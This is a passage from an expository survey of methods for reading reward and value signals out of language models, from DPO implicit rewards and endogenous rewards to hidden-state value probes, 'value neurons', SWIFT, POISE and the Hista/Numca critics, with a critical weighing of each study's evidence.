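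Researchers call these the *soft* Q-function and the soft value because the log-sum-exp is a smoothed version of the maximum. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the log-sum-exp lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The smoothing therefore adds at most 0.69 with two tokens and at most 11.5 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

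The soft value also differs from the value in the earlier example. It is the reward the best policy would get, minus all future penalties, whereas the ordinary value is the reward the current model gets on average. In Rafailov and colleagues' version, Q also includes β times the log-probability that the reference model gives the token, so a word can have a high logit simply because it is common.

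Comparing with the reference model removes this effect. For each token,

β × log(trained model's probability / reference model's probability) = reward for the token + V after − V before

The right-hand side has the same form as a prediction error. To calculate it for the solver, we need the soft values. Zhang shows that if the only reward comes at the end, the soft value at any point is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(reward / β), taken over the ways the reference model might continue. Suppose the reference model has the chances of success from the earlier example, and β is again 0.5:

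| Point reached | Reference model's chance of success | Soft value | β × log ratio for the step | Ordinary prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem read | 0.50 | 0.72 | | |
| Equation rewritten | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Quadratic formula chosen | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
| Correct answer written | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.46 | +0.70 |

The reference model chooses the quadratic formula 20% of the time, and the best policy chooses it 10.7% of the time. This gives 0.5 × log(0.107 / 0.20) = −0.31, which equals the drop in soft value. The log ratios have the same signs as the ordinary prediction errors but different sizes, and they add up to 0.28, the implicit reward of a right answer.

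Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit assignment in their summarization model. In one Reddit post, a user who had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit reward changed mainly at the tokens with these two errors, although DPO had only compared whole summaries. But they judged this by eye on a few examples, and they say it needs a larger study. A model that had learned only which details fit the post would also assign the false ones low probability.

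If the trained model's probabilities already include future reward, searching for the most probable answer should work as well as searching with a separate value function. The same paper tested this with *beam search*, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. When the search kept five, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-preferred one 10 to 15% more often, about the same gain other researchers had got with a learned value function. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, as expected when an imperfect reward is pushed too far. However, beam search was a standard way to improve summaries long before DPO, so the gain is weak evidence that the probabilities contain value estimates.

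### What the probabilities leave open

Suppose we add 5 to both logits in the two-token example, making them 7 and 5. The probabilities are still 88% and 12%, so the model behaves the same, but the log-sum-exp rises from 2.13 to 7.13. We can't tell from the model's behavior which number is the value. The added amount could also vary across the text, so an apparent rise in value during an answer might be only a change in that amount.

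The log ratio avoids the problem because it uses probabilities, which the offset doesn't affect. But it gives only the sum of a token's reward and the change in value, and there are many ways to divide that sum. The reason is *reward shaping*. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each point in the text, with zero at the end of every answer. Then change the reward for each token:

new reward = old reward + Φ after − Φ before

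When we add up the new rewards over a whole answer, each intermediate Φ is added once and subtracted once, leaving the old total minus Φ at the prompt. Φ at the prompt is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the ranking of answers doesn't change. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the best policy doesn't change either. Rafailov and colleagues add that rewards related in this way also predict the same preferences between answers.

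One training setup might give the solver a reward of 1 for a right answer at the end. Another might reward each step with its entry in the log ratio column (+0.13, −0.31 and +0.46) and give nothing more at the end. With the same penalty, both setups have the same best policy. The soft value goes from 0.72 to 0.85, 0.54 and 1.00 in the first setup, but is zero throughout in the second, because each step's reward already accounts for everything the step changes. A researcher who had only the two models' probabilities could not tell which setup produced the policy.

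Output probabilities alone leave the value almost entirely undetermined. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for a related form of training that rewards randomness, almost any function of the situation can be the value, because some reward makes the observed policy optimal with that value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes the extreme case, where the reward is the policy's log-probability and the value is zero everywhere.

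Researchers can narrow this down if they know that training gave no reward until the end of an answer. Each earlier log ratio then equals a change in soft value, so the sum of the log ratios so far gives the soft value relative to the start. After the solver chooses the quadratic formula, the sum is 0.13 − 0.31 = −0.18, so the soft value is 0.18 below where it began. The starting value remains unknown. Zhang proves that this works for an exact fit, but stresses that the theorem does not describe what training a real network produces.

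It can also fail when the model uses tools with random results. Suppose a model searches the web and finds a useful page half the time. Its chance of success jumps when the page arrives, but the model didn't choose the page, so the log ratios of its own tokens can't reflect the jump.

### Any model is optimal for some reward

The implicit reward is also weak evidence about what a model computes because it exists for every model. Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though perhaps an erratic one. To find such a reward, take any two models that give every token a positive probability and call one the reference. The log ratio of the other model's probabilities to the reference's, multiplied by β, is a reward for which that other model is the best policy.

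Reading reward from output probabilities works just as well for a model with random weights, or for a program that picks each word by how often it followed the previous word in some book. That program contains only a table of counts and no forecasts. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulated learner raised the same problem, since a researcher could fit action values to its choices even though it had never used action values.

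So the theorem redescribes a language model's probabilities but can't show that the model estimates value. The redescription becomes informative when it correctly predicts something researchers didn't use to construct it, such as people's preferences between new answers or the model's actual success rate from a partial solution.

The log ratio comes closest to showing the model's preferences, because it always measures which outputs the trained model gives a higher probability than the reference model does. It measures differences in the training reward only if training reached the optimum, and it measures changes in expected success only if we also know when the reward arrived.

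### Reward in models without preference training

Several researchers have applied this theory to models that learned only by predicting or imitating text. They rely on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior. In Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, the behavior is text that people wrote. If we assume that the writers were nearly optimal for some unknown reward, the Q-function that best explains their text maximizes the same quantity as ordinary next-token prediction. A trained model's logits are then already the answer, and they define what the paper calls an *endogenous reward*:

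reward for a token = its logit − log-sum-exp of the logits at the next point

This formula has no reference model, so the offset problem returns. If a token has a logit of 2 and the next log-sum-exp is 1.5, its reward is 0.5. If all the next logits were 5 higher, its reward would be −4.5, though the model would behave identically. When the rewards are summed over a whole answer, the offsets cancel, leaving the answer's log-probability plus a constant that depends on the prompt. So in theory, the endogenous reward ranks answers to the same prompt by the probability the model assigns them.

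Li, Xu and colleagues tested the readout on RM-Bench, where a reward model must score the better of two answers higher. It was right 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models that other researchers had trained on preferences. Asking the same language model whether each answer was good gave 64.6%. The near tie in the averages hides differences between subjects:

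| Readout or reward model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Best trained reward model on average | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |

The results on math and code matter most for a method that might reveal expected success, and they are only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The test also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained on preferences, so the results don't show that next-token prediction alone produces a good reward.

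In their tests, Li, Xu and colleagues also departed from the theory by giving later tokens less weight instead of counting every token equally. On RM-Bench, each token counted for 7% less than the one before it, until the weight reached a floor of 3% of the first token's weight after about 50 tokens. With unequal weights the offsets no longer cancel, so the proof doesn't cover the score that did well. That score also depends heavily on how an answer begins.

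The readout changes with the prompt. When the prompt asked for an academic standard, the endogenous reward agreed with the preferred answer in 77% of academic pairs and 53% of entertainment pairs. With an entertainment prompt, the figures were 30% and 72%. The readout can therefore be used to judge answers by different standards, but its dependence on the prompt is hard to reconcile with the idea that it recovers one objective that training fixed in the model.

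Li, Xu and colleagues then used the endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter math model to train that same model. Its average score on five math benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. One explanation, based on their theorem, is that a model trained only to imitate can make a small error and then drift further from the text it learned from, while training on the recovered reward limits the damage. A simpler explanation is that the training made the model favor answers to which it already assigned high probability. Before training, the model sometimes trailed off into nonsense or wrote Python code partway through a solution, and avoiding this could raise its scores without teaching it anything new about which answers are correct. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that the same process could amplify a model's existing biases.

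*LC-ERD* (2026) builds a later training method on the same identity and describes the reward in the logits as capturing the logical consistency of the training text. The identity alone doesn't support this description, since it would also hold for a model trained on nonsense.

### A half-trained model as the reference

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, likewise proved that *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. For the reward, they used the log ratio between the probabilities from the fine-tuned model and those from a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning, rather than the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities alone. This ratio measures what the model learned in the second half.

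They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples, then continued with reinforcement learning on this reward. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the fine-tuned model and preferred the new ones 55 to 67% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. They also tried the method with value terms calculated from the logits, and without the half-trained reference. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the new models won this often against the fine-tuned ones:

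| Model | Full method | With value terms from logits | Without the half-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 59.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 51.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 56.0% | 48.1% |

Without the reference, reinforcement learning made the models worse than fine-tuning alone. Li, Vu and colleagues explain that log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total and the reward favors short answers. Subtracting the half-trained model's log-probabilities largely removes this bias. They attribute the smaller loss in the middle column to noise in the logit-derived values. In theory those values should not change the best policy, but the result shows that they can still affect a real training run.

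Token-level rewards also worked better than giving the same total reward at the end of the answer, especially for Mistral. In the basic algorithm, both schemes push the model in the same direction on average, but the token-level scheme produces less noisy updates because it ignores rewards that arrived before a token, which the token could not have influenced. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the readout assigns credit to the right tokens. Better evidence is an example in which the researchers changed an overtime calculation from 5 × 1.2 to 5 × 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. Like the edited summary, this is only an illustration.

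### Testing value through agreement between models

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, use a different derivation to connect supervised fine-tuning to DPO. They explicitly include the offset, writing each logit as a Q-value plus an unknown amount that depends only on the text so far. To use the log-sum-exp as a value, they assume that the offset usually varies less between two points than the value does.

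To check the assumption, they split solutions to 500 math problems into steps, calculated the log-sum-exp after every step for several models, and used it to rank the steps for each model. If the log-sum-exp measures how good a situation is, the rankings should agree. The correlation was close to 1 among four models that started from the same pretrained model and were trained on different parts of one dataset, and lower but still positive for models with different origins or training data.

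Agreement between models only weakly supports the assumption. The four closest models inherited their logits from the same pretrained model, so their offsets are probably similar too. Even unrelated models might have larger logits after an equation than after a sentence, whatever the chance of success. A more direct test would compare the log-sum-exp with the model's measured success rate from each partial solution.

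Wang and colleagues also tracked the log-sum-exp at the first token of the answer. It rose quickly and leveled off after about 150 training steps. When they applied DPO to checkpoints saved during this training, the quality of the resulting models followed the same pattern. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning first brings the implicit reward into a reasonable range. But the training loss does not depend on the offset, so part of the rise could be drift unrelated to expected reward.

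Their theory suggested a useful change to training. In their derivation, the term meant to keep the model near its starting point doesn't affect the updates during fine-tuning, so they took smaller steps to compensate. After DPO, this raised a Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.6% to 21.5%, and a Llama model's from 17.3% to 19.4%. But with another preference method, SimPO, the Mistral model's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. The gains don't depend on whether logits measure value, because smaller steps can help for many reasons.

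### Where real training departs from the theory

The derivation of the implicit reward assumes that training reached the best policy. In practice, training stops early, uses a limited number of examples, and changes a network whose parameters affect many answers at once. If DPO raises the probability of one polite answer, it may do the same for thousands of others, including ones that people would have rejected. The log ratio for those answers reflects how the network generalized rather than anyone's judgment of them. Implicit rewards also tend to generalize worse to new data than a separately trained reward head.

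The formula also requires a penalty with a known β and a known reference model. Without a penalty, β is zero, and the best policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. Every other answer gets zero probability, so the probabilities don't show how much lower the other rewards were. Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit penalty either, so its theory instead assumes that the people who wrote the examples were all pursuing the same reward, with the right amount of randomness. Text from the internet has many authors with different aims, so a reward that explains all of it may not describe what any of them wanted.

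Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because the policy changes during training. Zhang analyzes a common kind of update, which raises a token's probability according to its advantage under the model that generated the data. This update has a different target from the whole-answer formula. After many such updates, the log ratio with the original reference model adds up the advantages from all of them. Suppose the solver often mixed up signs early in training, so the updates made it avoid the quadratic formula, and it later learned to get the signs right. The log ratio for the formula might still be negative, even though using the formula would no longer reduce the chance of success.

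Even the probabilities can be slightly wrong. Zhang notes that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities from the same parameters because of rounding and other numerical differences. Small discrepancies per token can add up over a long answer.

These problems matter less if researchers compare answers that differ in only one respect. They could take an answer that corrects a user's mistake, write a version that agrees with the user, and calculate how much training changed the relative odds of the two. A shift toward agreement would be a sign of a proxy objective, even if the model rarely produced either answer on its own. The shift could come from a reward model that favored agreement or from how the network generalized. Experiments that plant a known proxy during training can help distinguish these causes.

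## Predicting eventual success from hidden states

The log ratio tracks changes in expected success only if training reached the best policy and the researcher knows when the reward arrived. A value probe needs neither condition, and researchers can check its predictions against how often the model succeeds.

### Building a value probe

To read the solver's chance of success partway through a problem, we run it on a few thousand problems, save the hidden state at one layer after each step, and score the final answers with the checker. The simplest method labels each saved hidden state with the score of the answer it led to. We then train the probe to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and these labels.

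The labels are all 1s and 0s, but the best prediction usually lies in between. Suppose 100 attempts reach the quadratic formula with nearly the same hidden state, and 30 of them succeed. A probe that predicts p for all of them has a total squared error of

30 × (1 − p)² + 70 × p²

This is 25 at p = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 21 at p = 0.3, the model's chance of success from that point.

A single outcome is a noisy label, since the solver sometimes succeeds from a bad position. One remedy, called Monte Carlo estimation, is to sample many continuations from the same point and use the share that succeed as the label. This requires the model to write a lot of extra text.

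The other remedy is temporal difference learning, which uses the probe's own later predictions as labels. The loss for each step is the square of the prediction error:

(reward received + γ × prediction after − prediction before)²

Here γ is a discount factor, equal to 1 or slightly less. If an untrained probe predicts 0.50 when the solver has read the problem and 0.66 once it has rewritten the equation, training pulls the first prediction toward 0.66. Only the final prediction is trained toward the actual score, so information about scores reaches the earlier predictions over many rounds of training. The later prediction averages over many attempts, which makes it a less noisy target than a single outcome, but any error in it carries over to the earlier predictions.

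### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) give the most detailed study of such a probe in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. Their main model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The probe was a network with one layer of 1,024 units between the hidden state and a single output. They trained it by temporal difference learning with γ = 0.99999, which reduces a reward 1,000 steps away by only 1%. In the main tests, they read the probe after the model had received the problem but before it began its answer.

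Xu and colleagues tested how many of the hidden state's coordinates, the individual numbers in the vector, the probe needed. Each coordinate feeds into the probe through 1,024 weights. They ranked the coordinates by the sum of the absolute values of these weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe's AUROC stayed about the same even when only 1% of the coordinates remained, or about 36 of this model's 3,584. They call the remaining coordinates *value neurons*, after the cells that neuroscientists have looked for in the brain.

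The same pattern appeared in Llama and Phi models, and in tests on writing code and following instructions. A few dozen coordinates are therefore enough for the forecast, but the others may carry the same information. If so, another set of 36 might work nearly as well.

The forecasts were modestly accurate. Across four other models and two benchmarks, the value neurons separated problems the model would solve from those it would fail with an average AUROC of 0.67. A linear probe on the whole hidden state reached 0.60, and asking the model to rate its own confidence gave 0.52. The gap between the two probes is hard to interpret because they differ in both form and the number of coordinates they use. Xu and colleagues also reported their own probe's score at whichever pruning level worked best.

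Question length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. A prediction made before the answer begins can use only the question and what the model knows about it, so it may mostly measure how hard the question looks. When the probe instead read the last token of a finished answer, its AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but it may have been detecting signs of an error already made rather than predicting one.

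A probe trained on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, scored 0.69 on the easier word problems of GSM8K, compared with 0.66 for question length. So the probe learned something that carries over between sets of math problems, although length carries over almost as well.

### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model uses these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set them to zero while the model was running. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. When they zeroed random coordinates instead, accuracy was 74.6%. The model therefore depends heavily on the coordinates the probe selected.

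A drop in performance after zeroing the value neurons doesn't show that the model depends on an estimate of its own success, because those neurons may carry other information that zeroing also removes. Xu and colleagues also compared the results with factual recall, and concluded from their interventions that the value neurons are specifically tied to reward. The comparison helps separate reward from knowledge of facts. But solving a competition problem differs from recalling a fact in many ways, such as having to keep track of intermediate results, and any of these could explain a difference.

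A more basic problem is that a few coordinates in a typical hidden state have much larger values than the rest. Zeroing a coordinate of 50 changes the vector 50 times as much as zeroing a coordinate of 1. Most models also rescale the whole vector before each layer uses it, so removing a very large coordinate enlarges all the others. If the probe happened to select large coordinates, zeroing them would do more damage than zeroing random ones, whatever they encoded.

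Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons in layer 2 with four kinds of outliers that other researchers had found. *Massive activations* are the few enormous values in a hidden state, and *super weights* are single parameters that a model can't do without. *Rogue dimensions* are coordinates that dominate comparisons between hidden states, and *attention sinks* are tokens that draw attention regardless of their content. The table gives the model's accuracy after each intervention. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

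| Intervention in layer 2 | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% |
| Massive activations | 76.0% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| Super weights | 74.6% | 91.2% | 80.4% |
| Attention sinks | 73.2% | 93.0% | 81.6% |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% |

None of the known outliers accounts for the whole effect, though zeroing rogue dimensions noticeably lowered scores on both math benchmarks. Xu and colleagues still list large activations as a possible confound, and they also question whether the probe would select the same coordinates if the model's answers were sampled again. They credit an independent, preregistered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results. A more direct control would zero coordinates that match the value neurons in number and typical size but don't help predict success.

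They also asked whether reinforcement learning had created the value neurons. They trained separate probes on the original Qwen model and on two models that other researchers had made from it with different reinforcement learning setups. To compare two models' sets, they divided the number of coordinates in both sets by the number in either set. When each set contained 1% of the coordinates, this ratio was 0.28 for the original model and the first trained one, and 0.29 for the original and the second. Random sets would have a ratio of 0.005. A ratio of 0.28 means that about 44% of the coordinates in each set are also in the other.

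Many of the selected coordinates were therefore already useful for predicting success before this stage of training. If they do encode expected success, the model could represent it before being rewarded for correct answers in this stage. However, coordinates with unusually large activations would probably also stay in the same place during fine-tuning, so the overlap is also consistent with the selected coordinates simply having large activations.

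### A probe for prediction errors

A forecast made before the answer begins can't show which step of a solution went wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict the change in expected success over each paragraph. Suppose the model has a 0.40 chance of solving a geometry problem. It writes a paragraph noting that two triangles are similar, and its chance rises to 0.75. In the next paragraph it matches up the wrong sides, and its chance falls to 0.30. No reward has arrived yet, so the prediction errors are +0.35 and −0.45.

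The labels were Monte Carlo estimates of these errors. The probe's input was the average of each coordinate over the paragraph, after subtracting the coordinate's mean over the whole answer and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences between answers in the overall level of a coordinate. It also makes the input for an early paragraph depend partly on text the model wrote later, so the probe doesn't read exactly the model's hidden state at that moment.

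The probe again needed only a small share of the coordinates, which Xu and colleagues call *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected reward. They acknowledge that the names are analogies based on function, and that they selected the coordinates by supervised probing. One example is coordinate 1,517 in layer 5. In the solutions they plotted, it peaked when the model found the key step of a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dipped when the model made a mistake on a problem it had seemed likely to solve. The same coordinate was among the top 50 in its layer on a second set of math problems.

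Such plots show the clearest cases, and the average relationship is much weaker. Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs where the expected success changed by more than 0.3 in either direction. This would include both steps in the geometry example but not a rise from 0.40 to 0.55. Even with this filter, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. With a threshold of 0.1, which includes many more of the ordinary steps, it was 0.15. The Monte Carlo estimates are noisy, which lowers the correlation for any probe, and the best layers do better than the average. Still, the probe detects large changes in expected success only roughly, and small changes less well.

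Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers moved the peaks and dips of coordinate 1,517, while zeroing a random 20% barely changed them. That would happen if the model calculated prediction errors from its value estimates, as the theory requires. It would also happen if removing the value neurons disrupted most of what later layers compute, as the drop in accuracy suggests.

The prediction-error probe was more useful in a search. After each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next one, and the search kept the candidate that the probe scored highest. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for some of the methods tested, including one in which the model estimates the probability that a candidate is correct.

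| Method | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Qwen 2.5, 14B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 77.3% | 74.8% | 46.3% | 66.1% |
| Most common answer among several | 64.8% | 76.0% | 54.2% | 65.0% |
| Log ratio with the base model | 69.8% | 74.8% | 45.8% | 63.5% |
| Model's own estimate | 78.7% | 76.0% | 47.2% | 67.3% |
| Prediction-error probe | 79.6% | 82.7% | 54.6% | 72.3% |

The probe did best on all three models, though on two of them it beat the next best method by less than a point. Some of the other results are odd. For example, taking the most common answer usually works better than taking one at random, but it did 12 points worse for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fairest comparison is with choosing a random candidate, which uses the same search without the probe. The probe improved on this by 2, 8 and 8 points.

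All four candidates continue the same text, so they share the same value before the step. Ranking them by prediction error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the value after the step, and a good value probe would choose the same paragraph. The search's success doesn't depend on the probe measuring prediction errors in particular, but it does show that the hidden states contain information that distinguishes better steps from worse ones within a single problem.

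### Temporal difference features before value neurons

Two years earlier, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had found signals resembling prediction errors in a language model in a different setting, which they described in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 play a simple game described in its prompt. The model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose left or right again to receive a reward. The prompt recorded every earlier choice and its result. Over 30 rounds, the model often found the best sequence of choices, although its parameters never changed. A much smaller version of Llama stayed close to chance.

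Demircan and colleagues found the signals with a method similar to the one neuroscientists use on animals. They fitted a standard learning rule to the model's choices and calculated the prediction error it would produce at each step. The rule explained the choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards, and far better than one that simply repeated past actions.

They then looked for matching signals with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a list of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any one input. The features are often easier to interpret than individual coordinates, which may each help represent many different things. The best match was a feature in the 34th of the model's 80 layers, which had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error.

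Among many features, the best match will correlate to some extent with almost any slowly changing quantity, as studies of value neurons in animals have shown. Demircan and colleagues partly guarded against this by including games whose rewards or rules changed halfway through. The feature jumped at these changes, as a prediction error should. Setting it to zero made the model play worse and less like the learning rule. Doing the same to the least correlated feature in that layer did not make the model play less like the rule.

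In a second task, the model read the moves of an artificial agent that was learning to cross a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted the agent's next move better when the prompt gave the correct rewards than when it gave random ones, so it was using the rewards and not just copying frequent moves. Removing four features that correlated at 0.75 or more with the agent's prediction errors worsened the model's predictions, while removing uncorrelated features made little difference.

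The rewards in both tasks were numbers in a prompt and had no effect on the model's parameters. In the grid, they also belonged to another agent. The features therefore show that the model can follow expected reward when a text describes it, but not that it estimates the reward its own answers would earn in training. In a third task, which had no rewards, the model predicted a random walk through a network of named locations. Demircan and colleagues again found features that resembled temporal difference errors, this time for a rule that learns which locations tend to follow one another. A feature that matches a prediction error may therefore be part of a general method for learning from sequences.

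### Choosing the best of several answers

Several groups have used hidden states to choose among complete answers. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model answers the same problem N times and a scoring method picks one answer. A probe that detects only how hard a problem is would give all N answers similar scores, so it would pick no better than chance.

In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first tested how well a linear classifier could tell right solutions from wrong ones. They averaged the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over each solution to a math problem, compressed the average to 50 numbers, and fitted the classifier to those numbers. It was right about 80% of the time at every layer. The model solves roughly half of such problems, so guessing would be right a little over half the time.

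Their scoring method, SWIFT, keeps the tokens separate. It joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector for each token, and calculates two weighted sums from it. One is a score r for the token. The other passes through a function that turns it into a weight g between 0 and 1. The score for the whole answer is

(g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … ) / (g₁ + g₂ + … )

Suppose an answer has three tokens with scores of 2, −1 and 0, and weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Its total score is (1.8 − 0.1 + 0) / 1.5 = 1.13, which corresponds to a 76% chance of being correct. The second token's low score has little effect on the total because its weight is small. Training adjusts how the scores and weights are computed so that the predicted probabilities match the correctness labels, using eight answers to each of 6,000 problems.

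For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, compared with 7 billion or more for typical reward models. Using SWIFT to choose among four answers raised the model's accuracy on math problems from 47.2% to 55.4%, and choosing among 64 raised it to 62.6%. The best of the large reward models reached 53.4% with 64 answers. Part of SWIFT's advantage could come from training on this model's own answers to the same kind of problem, but when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of the large reward models on such answers, it still reached only 50.2% with 64. On the easier GSM8K problems, SWIFT averaged 89.0% across three language models and three numbers of answers, barely ahead of the fine-tuned reward model's 88.4%.

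The hidden states must therefore contain information about the quality of an attempt as well as the difficulty of the problem. But SWIFT reads an answer only after the model has finished writing it, so it can use any sign of failure in the text, such as a solution that trails off, and doesn't have to predict anything that hasn't happened yet.

*Internal Value Functions* comes closer to measuring value, because its readout estimates how likely an unfinished chain of reasoning is to reach the right answer. The readout performed comparably to or better than separate models that score reasoning steps, and used much less computation. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Probing Internal States of Large Language Models*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for checking individual steps with a probe of under 10 million parameters.

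### A probe in place of a critic

A value probe can also replace the critic during training by estimating the expected reward, which the algorithm subtracts from the actual reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* uses a linear probe for this in its POISE method. The probe takes as input hidden states from the end of the problem and the end of the reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty about each token.

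The motivation is a trade-off in GRPO's use of group averages. If a training batch has room for B answers and uses m of them per problem, the variance of the update is

(variance among answers to one problem + m × variance between problems) / B

More answers per problem make the average more accurate but leave room for fewer problems, which increases the second term. A probe provides an estimate without a large group of answers, so POISE needs only two per problem.

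POISE needs the second answer to avoid a bias. Suppose the probe detected from a correct answer's hidden states that the answer was correct, and predicted a reward of 1. The actual reward of 1 minus the prediction would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from its success. POISE therefore estimates each answer's expected reward from the other answer's hidden states, and it trains the probe on the same pairing. As a result, the probe learns to predict the model's average success on the problem, although it reads the hidden states of only one attempt.

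The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with several versions of the method and with PPO:

| Method | Answers per problem | Average accuracy on seven math benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 25.8% |
| Probe reads the same answer it judges | 1 | 40.7% |
| Probe reads only the problem | 1 | 47.5% |
| PPO with a separate critic | 1 | 49.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1% |

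The poor result in the second row shows how much the bias matters. POISE did slightly better than PPO without training a second large model. When the researchers trained on six kinds of task, POISE averaged 58.1% across 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The probe's accuracy stayed steady while the policy changed, because the researchers kept updating it on recent answers. A probe fitted only once might have become less accurate, since a model's value changes with its policy.

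In separate tests of prediction alone, the probe was competitive with a critic the size of the policy, and often better. These tests covered math, code, tool use and instruction following, with models of up to 120 billion parameters. The critic had less information, because its input was only the problem, while the probe's also included an attempted solution. The result shows that a linear readout can recover a model's average success on a problem from the model's hidden states, but not that it can track how one attempt's chance of success changes from step to step.

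### Critics that learn only the average

A separate critic is supposed to predict a partial solution's chance of eventual success. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They built a benchmark from partial solutions and had the model finish each one 20 times to measure its chance of success. They scored estimates by their average distance from these measured chances.

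Researchers trained a PPO critic on 40 answers to each of about 1,000 math problems while keeping the policy fixed. On solutions it had not seen, the critic's average error was 0.161 in its better setting. The error was 0.164 when every partial solution was simply given the average score for its problem, as GRPO does. The two sets of estimates were nearly identical, so the critic had learned how hard each problem was but almost nothing about how an attempt was going. Even on solutions from its own training data, its error fell only to 0.152.

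Chen and colleagues' result may not hold for critics in general. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and far fewer problems than a full training run would. Li and colleagues trained their critic alongside a larger model, and it did learn to rank attempts at the same problem once it had processed enough of each one. But Chen and colleagues' result is still a reason for caution about any value estimate that does well across many problems, because predicting the average for each problem can do almost as well.

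An alternative method, Hista, estimates value from hidden states without training a probe. It collects partial solutions to the same problem, finds those whose hidden states are closest to the current solution's, and averages their final scores. Each score is weighted by 1 divided by the distance between the hidden states, so closer solutions count for more. Suppose the three nearest solutions have distances of 1, 2 and 4 and final scores of 1, 1 and 0. Their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the estimated value is 1.5 / 1.75 = 0.86, compared with 0.67 for a plain average.

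With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average errors were:

| Estimate | Math | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the problem | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, on its training data | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Hista | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Two extra continuations | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three extra continuations | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

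Even a perfect estimate would show some error, because 20 continuations only approximate the true chance of success. If that chance is 50%, the measured value will be off by about 0.09 on average. Hista is therefore closer to the best possible result than it appears from the raw numbers, but it is still only about as accurate as finishing the solution twice and averaging the scores.

Hista compares only solutions to the same problem, so its advantage over the plain average can't come from recognizing hard problems. This makes it some of the better evidence that hidden states carry information about the progress of an attempt. Solutions with similar hidden states tend to have similar outcomes, but they may also share a method or an intermediate result, and that alone can sometimes predict the outcome about as well. The same paper's other method, Numca, ignores hidden states and groups partial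 solutions by the numbers that appear in them. On problems whose solutions involve many numbers, Numca's error was 0.132, slightly better than Hista's 0.142. On the other kinds of problem, Numca was close to the plain average or only a little better.

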